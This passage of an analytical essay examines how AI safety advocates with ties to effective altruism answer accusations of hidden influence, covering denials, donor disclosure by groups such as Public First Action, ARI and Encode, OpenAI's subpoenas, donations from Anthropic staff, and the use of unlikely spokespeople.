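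These experiments suggest that people will usually believe a true denial but still think slightly less of the speaker. That is another reason to keep the EA name out of material for the general public, even if a denial leads few people to believe the accusation. The experiments are of limited use for judging Anthropic's position, because the accusations in them were false and participants had no way to find a pledge list or a wedding website. None of the studies tested the worst outcome for a real speaker, in which the audience believes the denial and then finds evidence of the tie.

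### Partial overlap and "EA-adjacent"

In a later interview with Time, Daniela Amodei gave a milder answer, comparing herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without having a political affiliation. This is better than her answer to Wired because she concedes a connection, and the comparison fits someone who adopted only some of a movement's ideas. Some effective altruists welcomed the new answer as more accurate, while one suspected that she could no longer repeat the earlier one after it was ridiculed.

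Her comparison can also be used against her. Suppose a company president had never registered with a political party, but her husband had founded two of its main institutions, her brother had advised one of them, and several of the party's biggest donors had provided the company's early funding. Reporters would mention all that, and would consider "I overlap with it in some ways" a rather thin description. Partial overlap is a weak reply unless the speaker says which parts overlap, because it can mean anything from having once read a book about a movement to having led it.

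People in this middle position call themselves "EA-adjacent", the movement's own term for those who share its ideas or spend time with its members but don't claim to belong. The term became a running joke after 2022, because some people who used it had worked on EA causes for a decade and had most of their friends in the movement.

One explanation, popular among effective altruists themselves, is that people began calling themselves "EA-adjacent" in reaction to the collapse of FTX. Before November 2022, many of them happily called themselves effective altruists. Within a few days, the movement lost more than half the money it had expected to spend, and its best-known donor became known as a criminal. Members who had built their lives around EA assumed that everyone else thought about the scandal as much as they did. They began avoiding the name, newer members copied them, and soon this seemed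 merely prudent. On this account, the evasions are a mistake rather than a plot, since most outsiders had barely noticed that EA was involved.

The Pulse survey supports the last step for the public. The step is less convincing for the AI industry, where effective altruism was well known and many people blamed it for Altman's firing. People at AI companies had reason to worry about the association after 2023.

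In Britain, people who worked on EA causes were already avoiding the name before 2020, so FTX can't explain all of the reluctance to use it. They avoided it partly because they thought of effective altruism as a question (how can one do the most good?) rather than a creed to join. Others left because they felt the movement's leaders had let them down. And some people worry, with reason, that the label will be misunderstood. An AI researcher who says "I'm an EA" to someone who has read only about Bankman-Fried and shrimp welfare is telling the truth but will give the wrong impression, much like a liberal Episcopalian who says "I'm a Christian" to someone who has only ever met Mormons.

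People discount a Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win. An analyst may also avoid the effective altruist label, especially in policy work, because she wants her forecast about AI judged on its merits. This is a respectable motive, and plenty of economists decline to name a party for the same reason. It justifies not volunteering the label, but it doesn't justify dodging a direct question. A listener who asks whether she is an effective altruist thinks the answer bears on how far to trust her forecast, and a vague reply keeps him from judging that for himself.

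"EA-adjacent" isn't dishonest in itself, but it is nearly useless to an outsider who doesn't know what EA is. An answer in ordinary words is more useful. For example, one campaigner for PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, described having largely stopped identifying with EA, but said they always explain the connection when asked and say that they endorse the principles.

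### Disagreeing with the movement and saying why

Some of EA's fiercest critics think AI could kill everyone. Williams, writing in the online magazine AI Frontiers, objects to the movement's closeness to AI companies. He also thinks it is "too open to handing the future to AI", and wants humanists to lead instead. *Suicidal Compassion*, by Dan Hendrycks, makes a related charge in the same magazine. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, whoever or whatever enjoys it. Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

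Hendrycks is hard to dismiss as a newcomer trying to protect himself from criticism. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it. He is one of the best-known people warning about AI, and he thinks EA's moral philosophy is part of the danger, which shows that a person can worry about AI without believing in EA. A brief disavowal can't establish that, because it gives the listener no reason to think the speaker means it.

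Opponents can use this criticism too. The White House memo accused EA of putting "possible machine minds over Americans", and they can now cite an AI safety expert in support of something similar. Someone who read only the essay would also have an incomplete picture, because an argument about utilitarianism doesn't show where anyone's money comes from. Open Philanthropy has given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars. Researchers who take a grant don't have to share the donor's philosophy, and criticising the donor's circle is some evidence of independence.

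Holly Elmore, who spent years in the effective altruism (EA) movement and left to campaign with PauseAI, argues that accepting the label means vouching for the movement's decisions. She had wanted EA to mean only working out the best way to improve the world and then doing it. In her telling, the movement shifted in about 2017 towards recruiting a core of people for a handful of careers. The people who controlled the money and the teaching materials came to decide what counted as effective, and everyone else who used the name had no part in those decisions. She noticed that effective altruists were glad to be one community when there were benefits to share, but answered criticism with "not all EAs". She argues that if people keep having to distinguish themselves from the rest, perhaps the label doesn't describe them, and they can keep the friends and the conversations without it.

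She is stricter about money. She thinks accepting a grant creates a bond, and that a person who can't take responsibility for that bond perhaps shouldn't take the grant. She says that when she worked at Rethink Priorities, Open Philanthropy dictated what some think tanks researched and whether they could share it. This is one former employee's account, but it deserves some weight from anyone relying on Rethink Priorities' polling about EA.

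A reader who works in global health replied that he calls himself an effective altruist because he wants to turn good intentions into results, and feels no need to answer for people in AI. He and Elmore can both be right about their own parts of the movement. Elmore's answer is still a good model, because she admits she was involved and says what she once believed and what changed her mind. She gave up a community in which she had influence, which makes her disagreement easier to believe than if she had announced it when it could help her career or when she faced legal scrutiny.

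People have also disagreed about the movement's financial interest in Anthropic. In the 2025 forum discussion, one commenter guessed that effective altruists' stakes in the company might be worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Another replied that a movement whose allies hold that much of one company has a conflict of interest, even if nobody acts on it. People might go easy on Anthropic or hesitate to propose rules it would dislike, and a policymaker who learned of the shares would be entitled to demand proof that they hadn't influenced the advice. Neither commenter was hostile to EA. An advocate who has publicly acknowledged the conflict of interest is in a much better position when Sacks brings it up.

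### Saying yes

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, speaks openly about the movement, which the centre supports but does not direct. After the autumn attacks, he told AFP, in an article published by eNCA, that EA's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement could explain itself better. He sees the scrutiny as an opportunity because "people are curious to learn about us now", and he cited turnout at EA's October conference in New York as a sign of recovery. Forlini had wondered in September whether attacking EA would neutralise it or give it its biggest platform yet, and Robinson clearly expects the latter.

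His most useful point is his claim that global health and development has received much more of the movement's money for many years, although AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment. If that is right, EA is not simply a campaign about AI. The claim doesn't answer the complaint about influence in Washington, since a small share of a very large fortune can still fund many think tanks.

Admitting a tie has an advantage over the other answers because nobody can expose it later. It also helps other people. Each effective altruist who quietly drops the name may gain a little, but the name is then increasingly associated with Bankman-Fried and those who can't drop it, which makes a past tie more damaging for everyone who has one. If respected people admit a tie, the next person to be asked has less to fear.

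Admitting a tie to effective altruism supports a claim that critics already make. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the New York conference, praised EA's "pioneers", without whom, he said, nobody would take the danger of AI very seriously even now. The Trump adviser who wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" was making much the same claim about history. An advocate who admits the tie therefore also needs to explain why the argument is sound regardless of who started it. The movement's demographics may also be a problem. Forlini cites a survey in which it was 69% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32, which makes it easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite. A young man from the movement who honestly admits the tie may still lose a rural legislator's vote.

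As head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Robinson could hardly have denied a tie to the movement. His example shows that someone can admit a tie gracefully, but not that doing so helps people who have a choice. The AFP article notes the Amodeis' links to EA and quotes Robinson on the movement, but doesn't mention that he was on Anthropic's trust in 2025. AFP may not have asked him about it, but readers would have wanted to know, and being open about one tie doesn't remove the need to disclose others.

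There is little evidence so far on whether admitting a tie to effective altruism changes minds in politics. Conference attendance shows only how healthy the movement is. A friendly news agency article is a start, but no legislator has said publicly that Robinson's candour made them less suspicious of an AI bill.

### A check before answering

A speaker can test any of these answers by asking whether a reader who later looked up the facts would feel misled. The speaker should first list what an opposing lobbyist could find in an afternoon: pledges, past jobs, grants, shares, old speeches, conference talks, and relevant family ties. They should then read their answer as a stranger would, and imagine that stranger seeing the list.

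The answer doesn't have to list every tie. An expert testifying about how quickly companies should report accidents doesn't need to start with a pledge she signed as a student. Family ties also need some care. Several people on the forum thought it was unfair to quote a wedding website, and one who recruits for EA organisations said candidates had turned down leadership jobs to avoid that kind of attention. But the head of a powerful company who has chosen to answer the question, and whose husband works there on safety, can't reasonably treat his role in the movement as private.

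Applying the check to Wired's question would have led to an answer like this: "I don't call myself an effective altruist. My husband helped found two of the movement's main institutions, some of our early investors and trustees come from it, and its ideas drew plenty of people here to AI safety. We make our own decisions, and you should judge us on those." Some readers would have disliked that answer, but they would have learned nothing new from the forum post.

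## Disclosing donors and finding new ones

A critic can still ask who pays for an advocate's work, however the advocate answers the question about effective altruism. An organisation that wants to answer must decide whether to name its donors and whether to say how much each gave. It can also refuse certain kinds of money, or look for donors outside the movement to make the answer less awkward. AI safety groups have made these choices very differently, and the law leaves most of them free to do so.

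### What the law makes public

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. They list the name, employer, and occupation of anyone who gives more than $200 in a year, along with the date and size of the gift.

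A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that can lobby freely and do some election work. It doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, reports in *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* that it also doesn't have to disclose how much it has raised until it files an annual report with the tax authorities. If it buys campaign advertisements or gives to a super PAC, the public record usually shows only the non-profit's name. Journalists call such spending "dark money".

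Issue advertisements require even less disclosure. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, a non-profit that praises or criticises a candidate's record on AI generally has to submit only the annual filing if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". Broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before an election are an exception. A Senate bill would close much of this gap. The bill, summarised in the *DISCLOSE Act of 2026 One Pager* (2026) from Senator Whitehouse's office, would require any group spending more than $10,000 on elections to name donors who gave it more than $10,000.

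Donors have a serious argument for keeping their names private. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama couldn't force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members risked their jobs and safety if named. People who give to AI safety groups face nothing like that, though those who work at AI companies could reasonably worry about their careers. The argument is weaker for election spending. When the Court let corporations spend freely on elections in *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure rules, reasoning that voters should be able to find out who is trying to persuade them.

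### Names without amounts

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies on AI, so it could keep its whole donor list private, but it names its main supporters. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Omidyar Network (set up by eBay's founder), and Inclusive Abundance Action. It also lists a few individuals, including ARI's two founders, the former congressman Brad Carson and the tech entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend. ARI says it takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities and operates independently of its donors.

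ARI's public donor list is a good answer to the charge of hidden money. ARI has already disclosed that Dustin Moskovitz's grant-maker supports it, so reporters can't present that as a secret. The list also includes Omidyar Network, which shows that not all of the support comes from effective altruists.

But ARI leaves out every amount, and its list begins with the word "including", so there may be donors it doesn't name. Open Philanthropy's grant record shows that it gave ARI $3 million over two years for general support. Spread evenly, that is $1.5 million a year, which would be 15% of a $10 million budget or 60% of a $2.5 million one. An organisation could carry on after losing 15% of its budget, but losing 60% would force it to lay off much of its staff, so its director might hesitate to criticise the donor. A congressional aide could work out the real share from ARI's tax returns, but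 it would be easier if ARI published it.

ARI refuses corporate money, but its president, Carson, co-founded another group, Public First Action, whose largest known donor is Anthropic. ARI can follow its own rule while its president raises money from an AI company elsewhere. This isn't improper, but a legislator who has read about ARI's independence from corporations would want to know it.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, discloses its funding more fully. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists each gift of $70,000 or more with its date and exact amount. In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million in March, $600,000 in July and $22.7 million in October for general support, or about $26 million in total. It had given $8.5 million in April 2025. These figures show that Epoch relies heavily on one donor, but not how much that reliance has grown, because the October grant may cover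 several years. A hostile researcher could quote them, but would only be repeating what Epoch had already published.

### Encode and the OpenAI subpoenas

Encode is a small non-profit that worked on SB 53, the California law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In August 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself.

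OpenAI was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plans to restructure, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI suspected that Musk or other rivals were paying its critics. It asked Calvin for all his private communications about SB 53, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, also got a subpoena. He said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish", but that OpenAI had in practice demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

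Encode formally replied that it would not hand over any documents, because Musk doesn't fund it. Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 to describe the episode publicly, because he didn't want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. He said OpenAI had not responded to Encode's answer by then.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as standard in litigation. He said that Encode had sided with Musk in court and had not "fully disclosed" its funding, which raised legitimate questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, had been harsher, accusing the groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that she wanted to know whether their backers held shares in OpenAI's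 competitors. Some of the evidence for a conspiracy was thin. OpenAI suspected another group, CANI, of a tie to Musk partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

O'Leary's question was reasonable, but a demand for private messages about a bill went far beyond it. A company that wants to know who funds a three-person non-profit doesn't need to see what the non-profit's lawyer told legislators. Some people at OpenAI seem to have agreed. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

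Encode's denial was specific and no evidence in these reports contradicts it, which makes it a better reply than most. It still doesn't answer O'Leary, since Musk is not the only person with a stake in a competitor. Encode's *Donate* page lists several funders that have little to do with effective altruism, such as the Heising-Simons Foundation and Prince Harry and Meghan's Archewell Foundation. It also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Another listed funder, the Future of Life Institute, received $10 million from Musk in 2015, though its largest gift came later from Vitalik Buterin. A ten-year-old donation to one of Encode's funders doesn't make Encode a front for Musk. But readers need to know a good deal about AI philanthropy to connect the list to an Anthropic investor, and Encode could have disclosed that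 connection itself, along with the amount.

Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. It accepts gifts from ordinary employees, and says it has received some from staff at every frontier company who want their own industry regulated. The policy's value depends on a clear distinction between executives and ordinary employees, but large shareholdings have blurred that distinction.

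### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Public First Action has attracted the most criticism, much of it deserved. Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, launched it in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes strict AI rules. It is a 501(c)(4) that passes money to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First is bipartisan.

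In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to the group, citing the dangers of misuse and of AI systems that escape their users' control. It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic said neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election. The company disclosed more than the law requires by publishing the recipient, the amounts and the condition.

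In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed out an odd consequence of the condition. Public First Action had by then sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. If the group was honouring the condition, all of that money came from donors other than Anthropic, none of whom it had named, so voters couldn't learn who they were. Transformer found this ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. The criticism is hard to dismiss as an industry attack, since Transformer's founder used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

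Public First Action said its policy is not to comment on its donors. The best defence came from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who was named because he had given $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs. He told Transformer that using a non-profit in this way "seems pretty standard".

The sums have since more than quadrupled. The table's figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and those for Defending Our Values PAC and Public First come from the tracker's pages on each committee.

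| Super PAC, to 30 September 2026 | Total raised | From Public First Action | From Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.74m | $15.40m | $4.05m |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.41m | $7.94m | $0.30m |
| Public First | $4.91m | $1.00m | – |
| Total | $34.06m | $24.34m | $4.35m |

The last column shows transfers within the network, so including it would count the same money twice. Excluding those transfers, the three super PACs raised about $29.7 million, of which $24.3 million (82%) came through Public First Action from donors it hasn't named.

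Cohen was right that others do this. Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, found that the Republicans' main Senate super PAC had received 26% of its $175 million from an allied non-profit with anonymous donors. But 82% is a much larger share, and the Republican super PAC doesn't ask anyone to be more transparent.

Anthropic's condition also protects less than it seems to. Suppose a group has $20 million from other donors and needs $20 million for polling, staff and education. If Anthropic pays for those, the group can spend the other donors' money on elections. Anthropic can truthfully say that none of its dollars bought a campaign ad, although its gift made more ads possible. In June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given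 $20 million by then, and its July gift would have brought its share to at most 40%. Most of the rest came from people whom outsiders can't identify, so Public First Action can't prove that effective altruists didn't give it.

### A payment through Latino Victory Fund

The group's conduct in a Colorado primary was worse than its silence about donors. It gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. The super PAC then spent $1 million on ads for Manny Rutinel, a Democratic candidate for the House, and $1 million on ads against his opponent, Shannon Bird. Neither group announced the arrangement before Rutinel won at the end of June, and Latino Victory Fund didn't have to report the payment until July, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

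When Transformer asked about the transfer, Public First Action confirmed it. It said it had not paid for any particular ads and that Latino Victory Fund had chosen which ones to run. Using Latino Victory Fund also made practical sense because 40% of the district's residents are Latino and the group had endorsed Rutinel the previous October. None of this explains why the two groups kept quiet about the transfer until after the vote. Public First Action had earlier supported another House candidate, Scott Wiener, through someone else's super PAC, and that support became public well before election day.

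Rutinel had sponsored AI legislation in Colorado, and he has ties to effective altruism and a long record on animal welfare. An AI group paid for ads supporting him, but the ones Transformer looked at were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights, and mentioned neither AI nor his ties to effective altruism. Transformer says this was legal. The arrangement is still the best evidence in the record for Shyam Sankar's description of the movement as an "unseen force".

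### How Leading the Future compares

Leading the Future is more open about its donors than the group that campaigns against it. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, almost all of it from four people. Transformer's tracker shows $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Voters can look this up, and reporters often name the four.

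The network is less open in other respects. Its 501(c)(4), Build American AI, keeps its donors secret. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed, a project that tracks tech money in politics, counts $80.8 million in reported receipts for the network's super PACs. The difference could be pledges, later gifts or money for Build American AI. The Brockmans give in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms.

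The network may also be hiding where its money goes. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint the watchdog filed with the FEC about two of the network's super PACs. The watchdog says each paid virtually all of its money to a single company, formed shortly after the super PAC, to conceal what the money bought. A quick ruling is unlikely. NOTUS reported in May that the FEC had gone more than a year without enough commissioners to open formal investigations or punish anyone.

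Still, these failings don't excuse Public First Action's own. When its spokesman told Transformer that "anti-regulatory voices" were trying to buy the election, readers could check who those voices were but not who was paying him.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, the movement's main AI safety funder, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it wanted to serve many donors instead of mainly Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. The new name reflects its hope of multiplying other people's giving, as a coefficient multiplies the term next to it. The organisation turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join and built a team of ten to work with them.

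The timing of the name change invites suspicion. Eight days earlier, Fortune had published the organisation's reply to David Sacks's charge that EA billionaires had paid for the public's fear of AI. The spokesperson Roytburg quotes praised technology and scientific progress, said AI could speed up science and economic growth, and called concern about its risks "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The spokesperson thus addressed the idea that the funder is hostile to technology, but didn't dispute the $1 billion figure or say how much of the money was Open Philanthropy's. A critic who had just read the reply could easily think that the organisation had chosen to change its name rather than answer more fully.

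The evidence mostly supports the stated reason. The organisation couldn't have redesigned its programmes and hired a team in the eight days after Sacks made his accusation. It had also raised a $125 million fund against lead poisoning with a dozen partners, work that began in 2024. The announcement gave the old name in its title and took credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", which a funder trying to hide its role would be unlikely to do. But the EA link had been a political problem since at least 2023, and the announcement never mentions effective altruism. The organisation's leaders may have wanted both more donors and a fresh start, and nobody has published internal documents that would settle it.

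Whatever the motive, the name change has made the funder harder to recognize. ARI's supporters page lists "Coefficient Giving" without the former name, so a legislator who had read about Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington could miss the connection. ARI could fix this by adding "formerly Open Philanthropy", as most journalists do.

In 2024, Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and in the first ten and a half months of 2025 it directed more than twice that. It has helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away more than $4 billion since it began. These totals cover all its causes, and the two big shared funds it describes are for lead poisoning and for economic growth. An AI safety group funded by Coefficient Giving may therefore depend on Moskovitz as much as ever. To show otherwise, Coefficient Giving would have to publish the share of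 its AI grants that comes from other donors.

### New money from Anthropic's staff

Many of the new donors to AI safety are employees of AI companies, especially Anthropic. They lengthen the list of supporters but also give critics a new reason to ask about self-interest. The super PAC Public First shows both effects within six months. The figures come from its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers April to June and also gives totals for the year to date. First-quarter figures are the year-to-date totals minus the April-to-June amounts.

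| Source of money | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | $1,000,000 (66.7%) | $0 |
| Michael Cohen | $500,000 (33.3%) | $0 |
| Anthropic staff | $300 at most | $3,154,900 (92.5%) |
| Everyone else | $300 at most | $255,250 (7.5%) |
| Total | $1,500,300 | $3,410,150 |

In the first quarter, two-thirds of Public First's money came from a non-profit that doesn't name its donors. In the second, Public First named the donors behind all but $250. The number of named donors rose to eight, and the largest, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, or 29% of the total. By these measures Public First had become more open and less dependent on any single donor, but six of the eight worked at Anthropic, and together they gave more than 90% of the money. Counting donors doesn't show this, so a group that wants to show its independence should also add up the gifts by employer.

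Encode's distinction between executives and ordinary employees wouldn't help here. Peter Lofgren gave $999,900 and Shauna Kravec gave $500,000, and both have the modest title "member of technical staff".

Anthropic employees who donate to these groups may well be sincere. Rules on frontier AI cost Anthropic money too, so an employee with shares who funds a campaign to regulate the company could be acting against her own financial interest. But she could also benefit, because a rule that Anthropic already meets might hurt its competitors more. A list of donors can't show which is true. A case in which the group backed a rule that Anthropic opposed would be better evidence, and groups that take this money ought to be able to point to one.

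Neutral observers have already raised the charge of self-interest. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as "funded chiefly by" Anthropic and relays critics' suspicion that the company wants policies that would benefit its business. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen in a small group that has given more than $180 million to sway the midterms. During the September campaign against EA, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) applied the same suspicion to organisations that warn about AI. An advocate who replaces a grant from Moskovitz with gifts from Anthropic's staff will face a different awkward question, which some listeners will find worse. Moskovitz was an early backer of Anthropic, so the switch may not even remove the old conflict of interest.

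Donors with no link to either EA or the AI companies are harder to find. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded with support from tech workers, had nearly $400,000 at the end of June, compared with Leading the Future's $31.5 million. Larger sums tend to come from other rich people. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, funded a group that spent more than $976,000 on Rutinel's race. His money may answer the charge that effective altruists are paying, but critics can still object that the money comes from a billionaire. Foundations such as Omidyar and Heising-Simons are probably the best prospects, because they have long records in other fields and legislators are less likely to associate them with disputes in the AI industry.

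### What voters do with a donor's name

Political scientists have tested whether an ad's effect changes when people learn who paid for it. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack ad from a little-known group. The ad did less damage to opinions of its target among those who were also told about the group's donors. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that an ad from an unknown group worked better than one from a candidate, but that telling people about the donors reduced the group's advantage.

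Abby Wood found in *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information* (2022) that people in her experiment favoured candidates who were more open about money. So politicians can lose support for being secretive if voters hear about it, though voters often don't until after the election.

None of these experiments used an AI safety group or mentioned effective altruism, and most tested ads attacking a candidate, so they can't show how much support Public First Action would lose by naming its donors. They do suggest that its ads would become somewhat less persuasive, perhaps even less so if the donors were people at an AI company. The group therefore has a motive to withhold the names, and voters have good reason to want them.

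## Choosing spokespeople from outside the movement

Most people will never look up an organisation's donors, but they will notice who speaks for it. Several AI safety groups have chosen spokespeople who are unlikely to be mistaken for effective altruists, including a former Republican congressman from Utah and a woman who helped organise Trump's rally on 6 January 2021. Such speakers can weaken the accusation that advocates hold strange values without mentioning it. The accusation that advocates have hidden funding is harder to escape, because opponents will ask who pays the speakers.

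### Why an unlikely speaker may be believed

People learn more from advice that goes against the adviser's known leanings, as Randall Calvert argued in a formal model in 1985. If a legislator thinks a bill has a 50% chance of being good, and an AI safety lobbyist would endorse 95% of good bills and 80% of bad ones, her support raises that chance only to 54%. A conservative who dislikes regulation might endorse half of the good bills and a tenth of the bad ones, in which case his support would raise it to 83%. These percentages are invented, but with any similar ones the legislator would still learn more from the conservative's endorsement.

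His advantage disappears if the lobbyist pays him to agree with her. It can also disappear if she asks many people without paying any of them. If she takes a bad bill to twenty such conservatives, and each decides independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will endorse it. A legislator who knows she asked all twenty, and learns only that somebody said yes, should put the chance that the bill is good at about 53%, even if the man who said yes is sincere.

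### What happened when a Republican corrected a rumour

Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, tested unlikely messengers on a rumour about President Obama's health care law. According to the rumour, elderly patients would have to discuss options including euthanasia with government officials. The real plan was to pay doctors for counselling patients about end-of-life care.

For *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015), Berinsky surveyed 1,701 American adults online in May 2010. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read a news story containing the rumour, either alone or with one of three corrections. The first correction quoted the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older Americans. The second also quoted a Republican senator, John Isakson, and the third quoted the two organisations and a Democratic congressman, Earl Blumenauer. Both men had helped draft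 the provision.

In the control group 50% rejected the rumour, compared with 58% of those who read the Republican's correction. All three corrections raised rejection by about ten points over the rumour alone, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. The Republican's lead was clearer among the 876 people who passed two attention checks. MIT News' *Rumors have it* gives the rejection rates for this group as 57% at the start, 60% after the non-partisan or Democratic correction and 69% after the Republican one. Even in this group, the nine-point lead over the other corrections wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard. Berinsky later asked 1,354 people to compare the two politicians' quotations, and they rated the quotations equally strong, so the wording probably doesn't explain the difference.

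The Democrat's correction may have done some harm. Among attentive readers, support for the law itself was lowest in the group that read the correction, lower than among people who saw only the rumour. An AI safety advocate with EA ties could have the same problem if listeners accept the answer but like the bill less.

A week later, Berinsky questioned 699 of the attentive readers again. Those who had read the Republican correction were still the most likely to reject the rumour, but the share who did so had fallen by about ten points, and the groups no longer differed significantly. In a second experiment that autumn, people who had to reread the rumour in a memory quiz seemed readier to believe it, though the evidence for this was weak. So an unlikely speaker would probably do better to talk about AI than to keep denying that effective altruists are behind the bill.

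These results apply only partly to AI safety. Isakson was correcting a false rumour, whereas many of the ties between EA and AI safety are real. He was also a sitting senator who knew the provision well, and nothing in the story suggested that anyone had paid him to defend it. Someone who runs an AI safety group calls for AI rules as part of their job, even if they are a Republican. Berinsky also tested ordinary adults rather than congressional aides.

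### The people groups have put forward

Two former members of Congress lead Public First Action's super PACs. Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, leads the Democratic one, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, leads the Republican one. When the group launched more than $7 million in advertising for conservative lawmakers who back AI regulation, the line "Republicans know better" came from Stewart, Axios reported.

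Both men know how Congress works, but only Stewart is an unlikely messenger, because people expect a Democrat to favour regulation. His background didn't stop the press in his home state from covering the money involved. Deseret News (2026) reported that his super PAC had spent nearly $880,000 supporting Representative Celeste Maloy in a Utah primary. The article's summary added that founders of the biggest AI companies were funding both his group and its main rival.

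**Conservative organisers.** Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser, is chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI. His Washington Examiner author page describes the alliance as a non-profit that educates policymakers and the public about advanced AI. Steinhauser can write for a conservative outlet as a fellow conservative. He also helps other groups find speakers, including Amy Kremer, who now chairs Humans First.

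**Senior scientists.** Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, for work that today's AI builds on, and Hinton also has a Nobel Prize in physics. Their warnings carry weight because they are criticising a technology they helped create. They can also answer the charge of exaggerated fear better than a former congressman can, because they can explain how the systems work. But expertise in neural networks doesn't include knowing how to draft a law, and other eminent researchers disagree with them about the danger.

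**Religious and populist figures.** Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. Paolo Benanti, a friar, advises the Pope on AI. Joe Allen, who worked for Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, objects to transhumanism, the idea that technology can lift people above the human condition. He thinks it should trouble Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation, an objection clearly different from longtermism. But such speakers may want different laws from the groups that promote them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears.

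### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which many of these people signed. The single-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

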